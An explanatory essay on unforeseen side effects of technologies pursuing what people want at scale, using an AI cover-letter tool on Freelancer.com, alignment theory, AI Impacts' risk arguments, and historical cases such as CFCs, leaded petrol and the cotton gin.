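# Unforeseen side effects of carrying out human values at scale

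## What the problem is and how it differs from a badly chosen goal

A side effect is a change that is not part of an action's goal and that people could have avoided while still reaching the goal. Irrigation, for example, brings water to crops but can also spread waterborne disease. Researchers in artificial intelligence worry that a powerful system might faithfully pursue what people value, for very many people at once, and still cause things those people would have refused had they foreseen them. This overlaps with the better-known worry that designers will give a powerful system the wrong goal, but the two are not quite the same. A small case from an online job market shows the difference.

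On April 19, 2023, Freelancer.com, a marketplace where workers bid for short jobs that employers post, launched a tool that writes a cover letter tailored to a job post in one click. Workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing from January to September of that year. Almost two thirds of the eligible workers tried the tool, and it gave them what they wanted. Using it made a letter match the job post much more closely, by 1.31 standard deviations. Access to it also raised a worker's chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by 5.2%, although that estimate is fragile.

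Before the launch, workers whose letters closely fitted the job were more likely to get a callback. After it, that correlation fell by 52% across the market. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who never used it lost much of the advantage a careful letter used to give. Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the same platform in *Making Talk Cheap* and explain the loss with economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of signalling. An employer can learn something from a letter only because writing it takes effort, and takes able workers less effort than others. Before language models, a letter one standard deviation better fitted to the job helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Once a good letter takes no effort, everybody sends one and the employer learns little from it.

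How much harm followed is less clear. Cui and colleagues found no change in total interviews, hiring, completed jobs or wages, though they call this result preliminary. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before the tool, may also have caused some of the fall in the correlation. Unlike the loss of information, which was observed, the larger estimates of harm come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert calculate that if letters carried no information, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages would fall by 5%. Still, nobody asked the tool for anything shameful, and it did not misinterpret what users wanted.

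### Three routes to an unwanted effect

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) defines an agent as anything that it helps to describe as pursuing goals, such as a person, firm, government or program. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Developers train many AI agents with a reward, a number that rises when the agent does what they want, and training pushes the agent towards policies that get more reward. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so the reward usually tracks a proxy objective, something measurable that stands in for what people care about. For example, hours spent on a website can stand in for satisfaction with it. Optimisation pressure is how hard, and over how many options, the system searches for the highest score on the proxy objective.

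An unwanted effect can come about by three routes:

- (a) The objective leaves out something people value.
- (b) The objective includes it, but the system or its makers fail to predict the effect.
- (c) Each act is acceptable alone, and the harm comes from the total.

When people talk about a badly chosen goal, they usually mean omission, route (a). Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it also increases political polarisation. The objective did not include polarisation, so the system was not designed to avoid it.

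Suppose an irrigation engineer counts the villagers' health among the aims of the scheme but does not know that the new canals will spread disease. The engineer has failed to predict an effect, which is route (b), and a longer list of values would not have helped. Some cases fit either route, depending on whose objective one looks at. In another of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Ted wants a résumé filter free of racial bias and removes race from the training data, but the filter infers race from names, addresses and schools. Ted valued the right thing and failed to foresee that the remaining data would reveal race, so the case is (b) if one looks at his objective. It is (a) if one looks at the filter's own training objective, which did not include avoiding bias.

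The cover letters belong to route (c), accumulation. Suppose a machine-written letter benefits the worker who sends it by *b* and harms the other applicants by a total of *c*, spread so thinly that none of them notices any one letter. If all the workers use the tool, each gains *b* from their own letter and loses a total of *c* from the others' letters, for a net effect of *b* − *c*. If *c* is larger than *b*, they all end up worse off, even though each of them gained by using the tool.

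In principle, accumulation is a kind of omission, because a tool whose objective counted every other applicant would have weighed the full harm of each letter and declined to write it. But *c* can't be observed within any one conversation, and it isn't fixed. The first few machine-written letters do almost no damage, and the damage grows as more people send them. To find *c*, somebody has to judge the policy ("write a fitted letter for anyone who asks") and predict how a whole market will respond to it. Stating values better is only part of the remedy, and perhaps the easier part.

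The harm that the letters do to other applicants is an externality, a harm or benefit to people who took no part in the decision. Externalities can be good, as when a tool for scientific discovery benefits many more people than its developer, and some work only through prices, as when automation lowers the wages of people who never used the machine. A second-order effect arises when people, firms or nature respond to the first effect. On Freelancer.com, employers who could no longer learn much from letters turned to workers' reputation scores, and Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between reputation and callbacks rose by 22%. That response was sensible, but it may favour established workers over newcomers, who have no reputation yet and may also have been harmed by the letters themselves.

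Writers on this subject often use the words unintended, unanticipated and undesirable interchangeably. An effect is unintended if nobody aimed at it, unanticipated if the people deciding did not expect it, and undesirable if it is bad on balance for those it touches. Viagra began as a treatment for blood pressure, and its best-known use, discovered during clinical trials, was unintended and unanticipated but desirable. Factory smoke is unintended and undesirable, but the owner anticipates it. Decision-makers may also fail to expect an effect that others could have predicted. For example, anyone who had read Spence could have guessed what free cover letters would do. In 1936, the sociologist Robert K. Merton listed the causes of such failures, including ignorance and error.

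### Whose goals the system serves

An AI system is usually called "aligned" if it pursues the goals people want it to pursue, but this doesn't specify which people. Korinek and Balwit therefore distinguish between direct and social alignment. A system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects anyone else. Social alignment requires its goals to be consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Some well-known definitions cover only the operator. For instance, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a system aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. A system can meet that standard while doing a good deal of damage to third parties.

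Direct alignment can fail when the operator works out what she wants, when she conveys it to the system, or when the system turns it into actions. Social alignment has all of these difficulties, but with many people in place of the single operator. Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference with two versions of the story of Mark. In the first, the polarisation dismays him, and the case is a failure of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a goal. In the second, he learns of the polarisation and carries on, and the case is a failure of social alignment because the system did what he wanted at other people's expense. The software and its effects are the same in both versions, so inspecting the code could not show which kind of failure occurred. That depends on what Mark wants.

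Unlike Mark, a society has no single ranking of outcomes. Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no general method turns everybody's preferences into one consistent ranking, short of letting one person dictate. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask a socially aligned system to respect only the comparisons on which there is general agreement, and it has no instructions on the rest. For example, people may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. The larger the group, the fewer comparisons it agrees on. Social alignment also doesn't mean reducing every externality to zero, since a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may be worth having.

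This is a sensible standard for harms that people already recognise, but it is weaker for unforeseen ones, because agreement tends to form after a harm has become visible. Korinek and Balwit recognise part of this difficulty. They say that a system's effects must be known before it can be judged, and they propose impact assessments like those for highways and pipelines. Their best example is surveillance. When watching a person took a great deal of labour, governments watched only a few important targets, and a law against watching everyone would have been redundant. AI greatly reduced that labour, and the lack of such a law began to matter. The labour had protected people without anyone planning it, much as the effort of writing a letter had sorted applicants.

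### What scale adds

In December 2026 ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, in *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (2026), cites the same number from Bloomberg, which got it from the company, and compares it with the roughly 900 million that OpenAI reported in February, an increase of a third in about ten months. These are the company's own counts, and they don't measure how much any user relies on the answers. At this scale, an effect that touches one user in 100,000 each week, too rare for most people ever to encounter, would affect 12,000 people a week.

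The problem comes from uniformity as well as the number of users. One model applies much the same policy in every conversation, so a slight bias in its answers pushes everyone the same way. A billion human advisers would make different mistakes, many of which would cancel out. Models can also act on users' behalf. Mediasat reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, are now part of the $20-a-month plan. They run all the time, act without a prompt, and can, with permission, sign in to a user's accounts on websites. For some American subscribers they can also make purchases, each of which the user has to confirm. Confirming each purchase protects the individual user, but it does little about the combined effect of everyone's purchases, because no user sees what all the others are buying.

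### The argument for catastrophe, premise by premise

Cover letters are a minor matter. The argument that effects of this general kind could be catastrophic needs further premises, and AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets several of them out together with objections. (AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI, and an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss.) Three of its ten arguments bear on side effects, and their main premises are these:

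1. AI will have very large effects relative to the scale of human society.
2. Large effects generally raise the chance of large risks.
3. Developers do not understand the mechanisms inside their systems, and systems that nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences.
4. People who broadly agree about good outcomes today might, with much more power, choose outcomes that others would find catastrophic, and AI may give some of them that power.

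AI Impacts presents these as separate arguments, called "large impacts" (1 and 2), "powerful black boxes" (3) and "human non-alignment" (4). It also warns that its ten arguments often rest on the same evidence, so they should not count as independent evidence.

AI Impacts lists the objection that the "large impacts" claim is vague. Continuing to produce electricity has an enormous effect on the world compared with stopping, yet nobody regards power companies as an existential risk. An older version of the argument, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021), adds that it is unclear whether the comparison is with a world that has no AI or a world that stays as it is now forever. Anyone who wants to penalise an agent for changing the world too much has to answer the same question. The electricity objection succeeds against inferring "existential" from "large", but it does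 not refute the more modest claim that large changes bring large side effects. That claim can be checked against evidence. Histories of earlier technologies can show what side effects they had, and records of forecasts can show how many of those effects people foresaw.

Whether an unwanted effect calls for caution depends on whether it is systematic, which experiments and observation can often settle. The effect of free cover letters had a direction that economists could predict from theory. Minor acts, such as leaving the house, can also have large effects through long chains of chance. But as far as anyone can tell, those effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they give no reason for or against acting.

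The "black boxes" argument starts from how developers made the AI systems of 2024. They began with a random system and repeatedly modified it towards the behaviour they wanted, without building its mechanisms by hand. AI Impacts objects that this may not be so rare, as people have long used and improved biological products without understanding them deeply. Brewers, for example, worked with yeast for centuries before anybody knew what it was. The comparison is fair, though a bad chatbot update reaches a billion people, far more than a bad batch of yeast in one cellar did. The other listed objection, which is harder to answer, is that even if opacity makes undesired consequences more likely, it does not follow that they would be large enough to threaten humanity. Observing AI products after release can test the claim about likelihood, but it provides much less evidence about the size of the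 worst case.

"Human non-alignment" comes closest to the worry about carrying out human values at scale because it requires no mistake. The system understands and obeys its users, and the catastrophe is what all or some of them wanted. One listed objection is that human values might turn out to be reasonably similar, perhaps after long reflection. Another is that the argument applies to anything that empowers people, so it fails to single out AI. Even if the second objection is right, the danger remains, and the objection offers little reassurance if AI empowers people more than other inventions have. This premise is the hardest of the four to test. Surveys can measure how far people agree now, with the power they have now. But there is little evidence of what they would choose with vastly more power, because almost nobody has had it, and the few rulers who came close are a poor sample of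 humanity.

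## Past technologies whose effects were not foreseen

Histories of earlier technologies are the longest record of what happens when people get what they wanted on a large scale. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 case histories about health and the environment, ranging from asbestos to mad cow disease. The editors conclude that regulators' failure to act had costly consequences, some of which nobody could have foreseen. In many other cases, the people in charge ignored a clear warning.

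The editors' chapter *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes institutional ignorance from societal ignorance. In institutional ignorance, somebody in society knows about a hazard but the decision-makers don't, and better communication can help. In societal ignorance, nobody knows, so the remedies are research and a variety of technologies that people can adapt when surprises occur. One engineer's career produced a clear example of each.

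### Two inventions by the same engineer

In the 1920s, household refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, looked for a safe replacement and in 1928 settled on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that don't burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers began selling them around 1930 and later put them into spray cans, air conditioners and foams.

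The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them drift intact up to the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that ultraviolet light up there would split chlorine atoms off the CFC molecules, and that each free chlorine atom (Cl) would then destroy ozone (O₃) in two steps:

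Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom unchanged to start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. By 1974, CFCs had been on sale for 44 years. Before then, the European Environment Agency stresses, people did not know that an ozone hole was even possible.

The chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* shows that governments responded fairly quickly. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and the European Community agreed voluntary limits in 1979. Twenty nations signed a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985. That year, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production, and they later tightened it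 into a phase-out.

The scientists who warned in 1974 that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer did not predict the Antarctic ozone hole. Their theory implied a gradual thinning, and chemists worked out how polar clouds speed up the reactions only after Farman's team had measured the hole. The team was not looking for damage from CFCs. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman credits the rescue of the ozone layer to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

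*A Hole in the Sky* cites a World Meteorological Organization assessment that the ozone layer worldwide was about 3% thinner in 1997–2001 than before 1980. The Conversation's *What are ozone depleting substances* explains that repair is slow because CFCs last more than 50 years in the atmosphere. The layer now shows early signs of recovery, and scientists expect it to return to its earlier state around 2050–2060 if countries comply. Monitoring stations have detected new emissions of a controlled CFC from eastern China, so not everyone has complied.

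The European Environment Agency thinks people could have handled CFCs better before 1974. CFCs were artificial, lasted a long time and spread everywhere, so people could have known from the start that any problem they caused would take many years to go away. This is a good reason to watch such substances closely, even without predicting the particular harm. But it is easier to recommend after the fact. In 1930 the stability of CFCs was a safety feature, and plenty of durable new materials have done little harm. A regulator who had applied this precaution strictly would have stopped some of those materials too, though nobody has counted how many.

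Midgley's other famous product was tetraethyl lead, an additive that stopped petrol engines from knocking (burning fuel unevenly). It went on sale in 1923 and made engines smoother and more powerful, as intended. But doctors had known since antiquity that lead is a poison, and in October 1924 five workers died, some after violent delirium, at a New Jersey refinery making the additive. The US Public Health Service called a conference on the additive in 1925. That year Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

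He was right, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban in 1926 and recommended further research, most of which the industry funded. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, about fifty years after the warnings, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Exposure had reached whole populations, and lead lowers children's intelligence even at doses too small to make them visibly ill. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, partly because canners also stopped using lead solder. This protected later children but did not undo the harm to people who had been exposed while their brains were developing.

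Experts publicly predicted the harm from leaded petrol, but Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* lists it with CFCs as an example of "bite-back", meaning effects that are both unexpected and unintended. The essay also argues that planetary harms such as ozone depletion are harder to deal with than local ones such as those from leaded petrol, because many governments must act together. This is plausible in general (climate change is the essay's main example), but governments acted faster on CFCs. They agreed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, while leaded petrol stayed in use for 96 years after Henderson's warning. CFCs had only a few large producers, who could sell substitutes, and this probably mattered more than how far the gas had spread.

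### Warnings that came early and went unused

Antibiotics save lives by killing bacteria, but any bacteria that resist the drug survive and multiply. Each course of treatment therefore makes the drug slightly less useful to everyone else, and the harm accumulates. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture, when the drug had been in wide use for only a few years.

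Farmers began adding low doses of antibiotics to animal feed around 1950, mainly because the animals grew faster. In the late 1960s a British expert group, the Swann Committee, considered whether resistance could pass from farms to people. According to the European Environment Agency, the committee anticipated many of the later difficulties, but nobody properly followed up its concerns until the 1990s. The agency's case history says that those who watered down the committee's recommendations relied on "narrow considerations of what was precisely known" and gave no weight to what was not known. The EU banned the last antibiotic growth promoters in 2006. Resistance is slow to reverse once it has spread, and it is still unclear how much of the resistance in human patients comes from farms and how much from doctors' prescriptions.

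For years after vets identified mad cow disease (BSE) in 1986, British ministers reassured the public by citing the absence of evidence, although the European Environment Agency says nobody was looking for any. The government at first assumed that cows did not pass the disease to their calves, but research on this started only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. Experiments on whether cattle could catch the related sheep disease, a favoured explanation of where BSE came from, began in 1996.

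Officials do have reasons to wait. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, points out that courts usually require evidence of harm before offering redress, and that legislatures often do too. Requiring evidence makes them less likely to waste money on trivial concerns. It works tolerably well for harms that show up quickly and stop when the cause stops, but badly for lead or resistance, where most of the harm has happened or can't be reversed by the time the evidence is convincing.

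Irrigation schemes have spread schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Infected people pass the worms' eggs into water. The young worms develop inside freshwater snails, then leave and burrow through the skin of anyone who wades in. Under Egypt's old system of farming, the Nile flooded the fields once a year and the land then dried out, which killed many of the snails. Canals that run all year keep the snails alive. When engineers brought such canals to parts of Upper Egypt in the 1930s, surveys found that the share of inhabitants infected rose from about a tenth or less to about half or more within three years.

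By the time governments in West Africa finished the Diama dam near the mouth of the Senegal River in 1986, textbooks already described how dams can spread schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms that freshwater snails carry. The dam kept seawater out so that farmers could irrigate all year. In 1988 doctors in the nearby town of Richard-Toll saw the first cases of a form of the disease that was new to the area, and within a few years most of the people they examined had it. The dam had also cut off river prawns, which eat the snails, from the estuary where they breed. A cheap drug clears the worms, but people catch them again from the same water. Some researchers have tried putting prawns back, with encouraging results in one village, but the river is still far from restored.

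### When the effect runs through society

The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, separates cotton fibre from its seeds. A worker could clean about a pound of the common American variety a day by hand and about fifty pounds with a small gin. Whitney's 1793 letters to his father are about the fortune he expected to make, though some retellings claim that he hoped to reduce the need for slave labour.

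The cotton gin removed the slowest step in producing cotton but left planting and picking as slow as before. Cotton became so profitable that planters grew far more of it and forced more enslaved people to do the field work. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. The gin was not the only cause, since demand from British mills was growing in the same decades and settlers were seizing new land for cotton. But the cotton South probably could not have expanded so far without it.

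No well-known contemporary warned of this. Someone who thought about it might have guessed that making one step cheaper would raise demand for labour in the others, and the law let planters meet that demand with slaves. Slavery ended only with the Civil War and abolition in 1865, and no change to the machine would have ended it. The gin also did what its buyers wanted. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, it had direct alignment with the planters, while the enslaved people it harmed had no say.

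*Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians*, a 1952 paper by the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp, describes how steel axes affected the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of the Cape York Peninsula in northern Australia. Writers on unforeseen effects have long used the case as an example. Sharp had lived among the Yir Yoront and their neighbours in 1933–35. Men made and owned the stone axes, and women and children had to ask to borrow them, so each loan confirmed who ranked above whom. Men got the stone heads through trading partners far to the south. Missionaries who wanted to make life easier then gave steel axes to women and young people as well as men. Older men had to borrow from their juniors, and the trading partnerships lost much of their purpose.

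Sharp went further and predicted that the whole culture would collapse. Myths tied each clan to its totems, which were animals, objects and activities. He thought totems, clans and land fitted together so tightly that the system had no room for European goods. He had listed more than 220 totems for one clan of about 40 people. If the other 25 clans had as many, the total would be about 5,000, close to an inventory of everything in the world. The steel axe belonged to no clan, and thousands of other European objects would follow it.

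Taylor's *Goods and Gods* is based on three periods of work between 1968 and 1988 at the Edward River mission, where some Yir Yoront had settled with several neighbouring peoples. Adults and children could still name their main totems without hesitation. People had extended their myths to include newcomers, adding a few sentences to an old story about a fire to explain the origin of all the human races. They had merged the Christian God with Poonchr, a hero from the sky, and had invented a ceremony for making a dead person's house fit to live in again. Men still owned the axes, and women still had to borrow them. Taylor suggests that Sharp had seen a temporary disturbance over how to get European goods, which people at Edward River resolved by inviting the Anglicans to set up a mission.

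This does not make the contact harmless. The large initiation ceremonies stopped in 1946, and Taylor describes widespread alcohol abuse, violence and neglect at the settlement, without tracing their causes. Most of the Yir Yoront also lived at another mission, 65 km to the south, which he didn't study. Still, Sharp's prediction applied equally to the people Taylor lived with, and it failed. The social disruption Sharp observed was real, but he was wrong to assume that people could not respond to it. Anyone forecasting harm from a technology can make the same assumption, because the first effect is usually easier to see than the adjustments that follow.

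### How far people could have known

The table below sorts the six cases by what people could have known. It covers only the farm use of antibiotics, and its dates for irrigation are those of the Diama dam.

| What people could have known | Technology and aim | Adoption to recognition | Who warned | Size of the harm | How far people undid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have known at the start | CFCs: safe refrigerants | 44 years (1930–1974) | Molina and Rowland, 1974 | Antarctic ozone hole; about 3% less ozone worldwide by 2000 | Largely, but recovery will take until about 2050–2060 |
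| Experts warned and officials ignored them | Leaded petrol: smoother engines | 2 years (1923–1925) | Henderson and others, 1925 | Lead in the blood of whole populations | Sales for cars ended in 2021; harm to those exposed remains |
| Experts warned and officials largely ignored them | Antibiotics in feed: faster growth | Nearly 20 years (about 1950 to the late 1960s) | Swann Committee, late 1960s | Resistant bacteria; the farms' share of human illness is uncertain | Partly; EU ban in 2006, but resistance lasts |
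| Evidence existed and planners did too little | Irrigation: water all year | 2 years (1986–1988) | Egyptian surveys, 1930s | Most people examined in Richard-Toll | Partly; drugs cure, but people catch it again |
| Guessable, but no well-known warning | Cotton gin: cheaper cleaning | A few decades from 1794 | Nobody well known | Helped slavery grow from 0.7 to nearly 4 million people | War and abolition ended slavery in 1865 |
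| An observer warned, but of too much | Steel axes: easier work | About 20 years (mission founded 1915; fieldwork 1933–35) | Sharp, 1952 | Disrupted trade and authority; no collapse of belief | People adapted by themselves |

CFCs are the only clear case of societal ignorance. Experts already knew enough about lead, livestock antibiotics and irrigation that better prediction would have added little, and the failure was in how officials and companies used that knowledge. These six cases can't show that most side effects of technology are foreseeable, because they were chosen for their variety, and larger collections have problems of their own.

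### What the case histories leave out

Authors chose these cases because something went wrong, so the collections show that new technologies sometimes cause serious unforeseen harm, and by what mechanisms, but not how often. Estimating the rate would require a list of all new technologies, including the thousands that caused little trouble, such as the zip fastener.

The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of the people who wrote its 2001 case histories took an active part in the events. Farman, who discovered the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on it, and the asbestos chapter is by someone who had helped set up the first register of a cancer that asbestos causes. These writers know the details very well, but they may find it hard to remember how the evidence looked to somebody who doubted it.

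Hindsight also has this effect on people with no stake in the matter. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, told some of them how it had ended, and asked how likely each possible ending had been. People tended to rate whichever ending he had told them was true as more likely. A reader who knows about the ozone hole will likewise find the 1974 warning clearer than it was. Scientists had already warned in 1970–71 that supersonic airliners such as Concorde might damage the ozone layer, but airlines bought so few that the threat never grew large. An official in 1974 had therefore heard two warnings about ozone in four years, each about a different cause, and had no measurements yet to tell which mattered.

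Collections of disasters also omit good surprises. The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899 for pain and fever. Trials in the 1970s and 1980s showed that small daily doses help people who have had a heart attack avoid another. For some eighty years, people weighing aspirin's benefits against side effects such as stomach bleeding could not have counted one of its most important uses.

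Fears that came to nothing are missing for the same reason. Caution has side effects too. Hansen and Tickner describe one such fear in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19. Scientists had seen new strains cause a few cases at the end of one flu season and an epidemic in the next. According to one theory, big epidemics came every 11 years, so the next was due in 1977. According to another, deadly strains came back after 60 or 70 years.

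On 24 March 1976 President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, after the experts he had called in voted unanimously in favour. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The committee never properly discussed this, reportedly because its leaders thought that distribution would take too long. In England, researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four of them developed only minor symptoms. The programme went ahead and vaccinated about 40 million people. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six of those patients had died. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people than unvaccinated people. The government stopped the programme, and no epidemic occurred.

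Hansen and Tickner reasonably doubt that the decision was plainly wrong given what people knew at the time. If the flu had come back, the cases among soldiers at Fort Dix would now be a textbook example of an early warning. Storing the vaccine looks like the better choice today, but it could have been worse if an epidemic had spread quickly. The episode also had unplanned benefits, including new knowledge about vaccine doses and a national system for monitoring disease.

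### Counting the false alarms

Frequent false alarms would be a serious argument against the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may act on a serious suspected hazard before the science is settled. When the European Environment Agency prepared the 2001 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, its editors asked industry representatives for examples and received none that they thought suitable. The 2013 volume therefore includes a review by Hansen and Tickner of alleged false alarms. It builds on a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

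They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 alleged cases, most of them from a few works. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if a regulator had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (a probability of at least 67%) that the activity did not pose it. For each case they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and at individual studies only if there were no reviews.

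Four of the 88 passed:

- the swine flu vaccinations of 1976;
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that doesn't seem to work in people;
- American officials' decision in 1971 to have more maize planted in case a crop disease came back as badly as the year before;
- the long reluctance of the US Food and Drug Administration to allow irradiation of food.

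About a third of the cases turned out to be real risks. Acid rain, for example, damaged sensitive forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the science was still unsettled. The rest were alarms that no regulator acted on, hazards whose critics had considered only one of several risks, or cases where removing one risk would have created another. Nitrites in cured meat belong to this last group. They can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. American regulators made producers use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar compound, and the residue in meat fell to a fifth of its earlier level with no loss of protection against botulism.

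Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that the fear of them is misplaced. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) replied that the journal article's criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had shown any harm. In his examples, the article treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. He argues that such criteria can classify even nonexistent risks as "real", which might explain why so few false alarms turned up.

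The count also depends on the definition of a false alarm. Fear of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine doesn't qualify, despite strong evidence against a link with autism, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, even though vaccination rates in Britain fell. Unsettled cases count as neither false alarms nor real risks. Leaving out these cases and the smaller categories gives 4 false alarms and about 29 real risks, so false alarms make up roughly one in eight cases instead of one in 22. Neither figure is the error rate of cautious regulation, because the 88 cases come from writers who were looking for overreactions. Case histories of disasters are selective in a similar way.

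The review shows that a published claim of overreaction is weak evidence that anyone overreacted, since by its classification about a third of such claims concerned real hazards. It gives much less reason to think that caution does little harm. A needless warning label leaves a record that somebody can look up later. If regulators in 1930 had blocked every new chemical that lasts for decades, they would have prevented the ozone hole, but there would be no record of the useful products that nobody then developed.

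## Why people miss the effects of their own actions

In 1930 nobody knew that CFCs could destroy ozone, but doctors had long known that lead was a poison. People can miss an effect for different reasons. Robert Merton listed five in his 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, and cautioned that unanticipated effects are not necessarily bad. More knowledge would remove some of the five, but not all.

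### Merton's five sources

The most obvious reason is ignorance. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner near Geelong in Australia, released about two dozen rabbits for hunting. Settlers had brought rabbits to Australia many times before with little effect. But Austin's included wild English rabbits, which coped better than tame ones, and within about fifty years their descendants had spread over much of the continent. More knowledge would have helped, but Merton points out that acquiring it takes time and effort, and people who tried to predict everything would have none left for anything else. Some outcomes also depend on differences too small for anyone to measure.

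The second source is error, and Merton thought the most common error was assuming that what worked before will work again. Queensland's sugar industry imported cane toads in 1935 because toads seemed to have controlled beetles in Puerto Rico. But Queensland's adult beetles fed mostly out of the toads' reach, and the toads became a pest themselves. Knowledge is most useful against this kind of failure. A careful field trial could have exposed the mistake, though people who act from habit rarely think they need one.

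Merton calls the third source the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that someone wants the immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will follow. The makers of leaded petrol fit this description fairly well. The neglected effect can also be good. One of Merton's examples is Adam Smith's investor, who seeks only his own profit but "is led by an invisible hand" to serve the public (Smith, quoted by Econlib, a free-market economics website). More knowledge helps little if nobody has a reason to use it. Making people pay for the harm they cause would probably help more.

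The fourth source, basic values, matters most for a system that carries out what people value. People sometimes act because their values require it, regardless of the consequences. In an example Merton took from the sociologist Max Weber, some Protestants worked hard and saved because they thought these were religious duties. They grew rich, and their wealth then weakened the strict way of life that had produced it. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, saw this happening in the eighteenth century, but still told Methodists it was their duty to earn and save all they could. He hoped that giving the money away would protect them.

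The last source is self-defeating prediction. People can read a forecast about themselves and act on it, whereas astronomers' forecasts don't affect when Halley's comet returns. Karl Marx predicted that wealth would become concentrated while workers grew poorer. Merton suggests that the socialist movement helped workers to organise and bargain, which slowed the trend Marx had predicted.

More knowledge can make a forecast fail, because the forecast is itself new knowledge that people act on. Forecasters can sometimes allow for this reaction, as the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954. Suppose a radio station forecasts that *p*% of drivers will take the motorway, and drivers avoid roads they expect to be busy, so that (80 − 0.6*p*)% actually take it. If the station forecasts 80%, only 32% take the motorway, but a forecast of 50% comes true. An accurate forecast always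 exists if the response changes continuously with the forecast, but to find it the station has to know how strongly drivers respond.

### When people respond to the change

The same difficulty arises without a published forecast, because people also respond to the change itself. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. A more efficient machine costs less per hour to run, so people use it more. Economists call this the rebound effect.

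Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage change in use when the cost of use rises by 1%. If efficiency doubles, the cost of use halves. With a constant elasticity *e*, the two results are:

new use = old use × (½)^*e*

new energy = old energy × (½)^*e* ÷ 2

If each unit of use takes half as much energy as before and the elasticity is −1.2, use rises to 2.3 times its old level and total energy use rises by about 15%. If the elasticity is −0.5, use rises by only 41% and total energy use falls by about 29%. An engineer who assumed that people's habits would stay the same would predict a 50% saving in both cases. Efficiency saves energy only if the elasticity is smaller than 1 in size, and planners rarely know the elasticity beforehand.

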